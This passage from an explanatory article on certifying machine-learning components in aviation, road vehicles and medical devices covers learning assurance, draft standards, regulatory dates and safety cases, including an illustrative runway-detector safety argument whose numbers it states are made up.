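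A shuttle that drives at 36 km/h on a fenced lane with no other traffic should stop for any solid object ahead, so its monitor doesn't need to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post. With the same brakes and delays as before, the fallback has to take control 15 m from an obstacle instead of 95 m. No following car can hit the shuttle when it stops, so false alarms are merely annoying.

Engineers could restrict a vision-based landing system to the part of the approach where the pilots can still break off and climb away. The system would then be unavailable close to the ground, where the pilots might need it most in poor visibility. Similarly, a shuttle restricted to a fenced lane is much less useful than a car that can drive anywhere.

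A narrow ODD helps only if the system can detect when it is operating outside the ODD. The ODD in the runway experiment required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset contained no weather information, so the ODD monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. It could not reject an image because of fog.

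## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

Before an airline can use a landing system like the one in the runway experiment, its developer has to convince a regulator that it is safe. Aviation regulators have so far accepted neural networks only where a failure would do limited harm. Driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads, even though their failures can kill people. This difference exists mainly because the two industries differ in who has to accept the safety evidence and when.

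### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to replace the missing low-level requirements with learning assurance, meaning planned activities that give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. In the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the network must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and be robust.

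Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the version that an international committee is drafting, developers use the first V to write requirements for the learned part, prepare data, and train and test the network. In the second V, they put the trained network on the aircraft's computer and verify it there. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that this second half relies heavily on existing guidance, and describes a project to build a chip design and compiler that could meet that guidance.

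EASA's main objectives, applied to a runway detector, look like this:

| Subject | What the developer must show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| data | the data meet stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels | enough images of wet runways, with the corners marked correctly |
| performance | the network reaches its targets on independent data from realistic conditions | results from airports absent from the training set |
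| generalisation | a numerical limit on the error for new inputs | at most one dangerous error in 1,000 approaches |
| robustness | the output stays acceptable under small changes, noise and adverse conditions | a dirty lens barely moves the detected runway |
| conversion | moving the network to the aircraft's computer doesn't make it worse | the same images give the same results on both machines |

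The generalisation objective is probably the hardest to meet. Standard generalisation bounds are too loose to help, and a bound from a test set doesn't cover distribution shift. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine extensive testing with theory. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the results of MLEAP, a two-year research project on practical ways to satisfy learning assurance.

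EASA's objectives are not binding yet. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, though it can apply them to individual projects. It initially accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at assurance level A or B. Developers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

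EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be somewhere else or absent. EASA is developing the binding rules separately. It published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, as EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The comment period closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

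### The draft standard

The committee behind the W is a joint group of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE. Its standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The draft described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before release. Engineers still start with a hazard analysis, and if it assigns the function a level above C, they can't use the standard. The committee says it set this limit because the technology is new.

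The standard hasn't been published, as far as the latest records show. The European group EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on its *WG-114* page on 27 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. A year earlier, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, the target had been June 2026. *GURU*, a paper from November 2026, also lists it as in development. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

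The committee treats a network in service as software that is either correct or incorrect. A network that is wrong on some inputs can still count as correct, because the requirement can include the permitted error. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) adds a confidence interval to such requirements and checks it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the test results many times and recalculating the error each time. Suppose the average error may be at most 100 kg, and the test gives 95 kg. If the recalculated averages mostly lie between 88 and 103 kg, the network fails, because the test can't rule out an average error above 100 kg.

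### The FAA and the Collins altitude adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from a real product instead of a general standard. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace had a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and wanted to replace its slow algorithm with a compact neural network. Pilots decide whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D, where a failure has only a minor effect.

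Collins submitted a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its data and training, along with the results of tests against the function's requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded this in an issue paper, a document for settling questions that the rules don't answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, call the project a pathfinder.

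The Collins agreement covered a carefully chosen first case. Level D requires neither tests of low-level requirements nor structural coverage, the two parts of conventional practice that fit neural networks worst. The old algorithm could presumably serve as a test oracle, much as the table does for collision avoidance. Runway detectors have no such oracle, so the agreement is a weak precedent for them.

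### Should regulators judge the process or the model?

The FAA objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished product. It wants evidence about six characteristics of the trained model:

- how closely its outputs match the modelling data
- its behaviour inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
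- how much its output changes when the input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

D'Amour's results with 50 image classifiers support the FAA's view. The same process produced all 50, but they behaved differently on unusual images, so an auditor who examined only the process would have had to approve all of them or none.

The best argument for the committee's approach is that tests of the finished model can't reveal mistakes that the training and test labels share, so someone has to check how annotators labelled the images. Because the weights can't be traced to requirements, the committee also relies on a controlled process to limit errors that reviewers might have spotted in ordinary code.

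The two kinds of evidence reveal different errors, so a regulator needs both. The disagreement is over how much weight each should get. The American industry group AIA takes a third position, that regulators should judge a network by its role in the whole system and not regulate the model itself. It also argues that a network shouldn't face stricter safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risks. That is a reasonable rule for how safe the product must be, but developers may need different evidence to show that a network is equally safe.

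An FAA-sponsored initiative proposed another way to judge the product, called the Overarching Properties. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) lists these as intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent is close to validation and correctness to verification. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond its intended behaviour does no unacceptable harm. Engineers can use traceability to check innocuity in ordinary code, but not in a neural network.

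### Four standards for road vehicles

Carmakers use several standards together, because each deals with a different way for a car to become dangerous.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults, such as a broken camera cable or a bug in the braking code. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (up to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. (In aviation, A is the strictest.) Removing the driver can raise the level, because nobody in the car can take over. At level D, the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, but it has no such figure for software.

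ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies rather than faults, such as when the camera and code work as designed but the detector misses a man carrying a mattress. It also covers foreseeable misuse. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find the unknown ones. They can't list the unknown ones, so they need a lot of driving to show that few remain, and this approach has the limits that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

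ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to machine learning. It covers the safety requirements for a learned component, the quality of its data, its training and testing, and monitoring after release. Engineers applying it to the case of the man with the mattress would be led to check whether the dataset specification included people carrying large objects.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the manufacturer to argue that the whole vehicle is safe, including its maintenance and its behaviour after a crash, and lists topics the argument must address. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. The manufacturer also has to define measurements that would show, once the vehicle is in service, if part of the argument is wrong. For Waymo, one might be the number of times a car passes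 a stopped school bus.

US federal law doesn't require any of the four. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can act when it finds a defect. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. In the European Union, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it.

### Planned changes to medical devices

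Medical regulators have gone further than aviation regulators in dealing with networks that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a device again if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it intends to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

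In its guidance, the FDA asks that a predetermined change control plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For a network that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, the manufacturer might plan to add images from new machines once a year and retrain. It would release the new version only if it still found at least 90% of the cases in a sealed test set from several hospitals. If the FDA had authorised the network only for adults, using it on children would normally require a new application.

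If the plan compares each version with the previous one and allows a loss of one percentage point, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed avoids this. The manufacturer also needs new test images from time to time, because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use.

### Dates under the EU AI Act

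The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management, and the later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

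The EU AI Act's duties apply to aircraft and cars mainly through each sector's own rules, and EASA has responded for aviation with NPA 2025-07. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies EN 18286:2026 as the first official standard for complying with the Act. Companies that apply it are presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. This is evidence about a company's procedures, which can be excellent even if the network it sells is inaccurate.

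### An argument for a runway detector

A safety case connects test results, proofs and audits, which are not conclusive by themselves, in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual building blocks as claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

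AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Developers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they write part of the safety argument and collect the evidence for it. The draft aviation standard draws on both AMLAS and UL 4600.

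A runway detector is a realistic example because the FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean have flight-tested a landing guidance system of this kind, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. The following argument and its numbers are made up. The main claim is that, in clear daylight, the system misplaces the runway by more than 20 m without issuing a warning on at most one approach in 100,000.

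| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 20 m is the right limit | hazard analysis and simulator trials with pilots | tired pilots may react differently |
| 2. the data cover the ODD | image counts by runway type, season and sun angle | conditions that nobody listed |
| 3. the network makes such an error on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches to new runways without one | whether the approaches were independent |
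| 4. small image changes have little effect | formal verification around the test images | larger changes, such as glare |
| 5. the aircraft's computer gives the same results | the same images run on both machines | very little |
| 6. a monitor catches 99% of the errors | comparison with satellite positioning, tested on simulated errors | whether real errors look like the simulated ones |

Multiplying the rates in claims 3 and 6 gives the required 1 in 100,000. Claim 6 is the weakest because supporting it requires about 300 real errors, all of them caught, and the flight tests produced none. Better network performance in claim 3 also leaves less natural evidence for claim 6.

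Claim 3 could also be much weaker than it looks. If the 3,000 approaches were to only 100 runways, the tester may have as few as 100 independent trials. With 100 trials, the limit is 3%, and the monitor would have to catch 99.97% of the errors.

A single mistake can undermine several claims. On some runways, aircraft have to land beyond a line painted well past the start of the pavement. Suppose the airport database gives the position of the start of the pavement instead of the line. Developers use the database to label the training images, testers use it to label the test images, and the monitor uses it to calculate where the runway should be. The network learns the wrong point, passes the test and agrees with the monitor. Each row of the table has evidence, but the evidence for claims 2, 3 and 6 depends on the same database. An independent survey of a few runways would reveal the error.

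### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. An earlier example is the British military's Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

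Defenders reply that any method of approval has this problem. A team working to DO-178C also wants to pass, and the reasons why meeting its objectives should make software safe are mostly unstated and so harder to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases and improve them. Assurance 2.0, a newer method from Bloomfield and Rushby, requires authors to look for reasons to doubt each claim and record how they resolved each doubt.

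Recording doubts helps only if somebody looks for them seriously. A developer could fill the third column of the runway argument with harmless doubts about tired pilots and never think of the database. A reviewer who doesn't work for the developer, and is assigned to find the flaw, is more likely to ask where all the labels came from. Lee and colleagues add that classical safety cases assume the system stays much the same after approval, which is a particular problem for neural networks. If developers retrain a network every few months, somebody has to check again which claims still hold.

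### What each sector permits

| | Networks permitted now | Possible harm from a failure | Who must accept the evidence first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aviation | low-criticality functions, case by case, such as the Collins adviser at level D | minor, or major at level C | FAA or EASA |
| road vehicles | driverless taxis in several American cities | death | no federal approval in the US, though some states require permits |
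| medicine | software that analyses medical images, sometimes without a doctor | a missed or wrong diagnosis | FDA, for most devices of this kind |

Medical regulators can accept high error rates. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor interpreting them. In the main trial, it missed about 13% of the patients with more than mild disease. But many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all, so the FDA could compare IDx-DR with no screening. Patients can also come back for another test, whereas pilots have only seconds to notice that a system has misplaced the runway.

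The safety levels of cars and aircraft are closer than the rules suggest. At 25 mph, the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. The aviation target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, although one accident can kill hundreds of people. Cars and aircraft differ more in when the evidence is required: an aircraft manufacturer has to justify each critical system before carrying passengers, while Waymo could gather much of its evidence with passengers already in the car.
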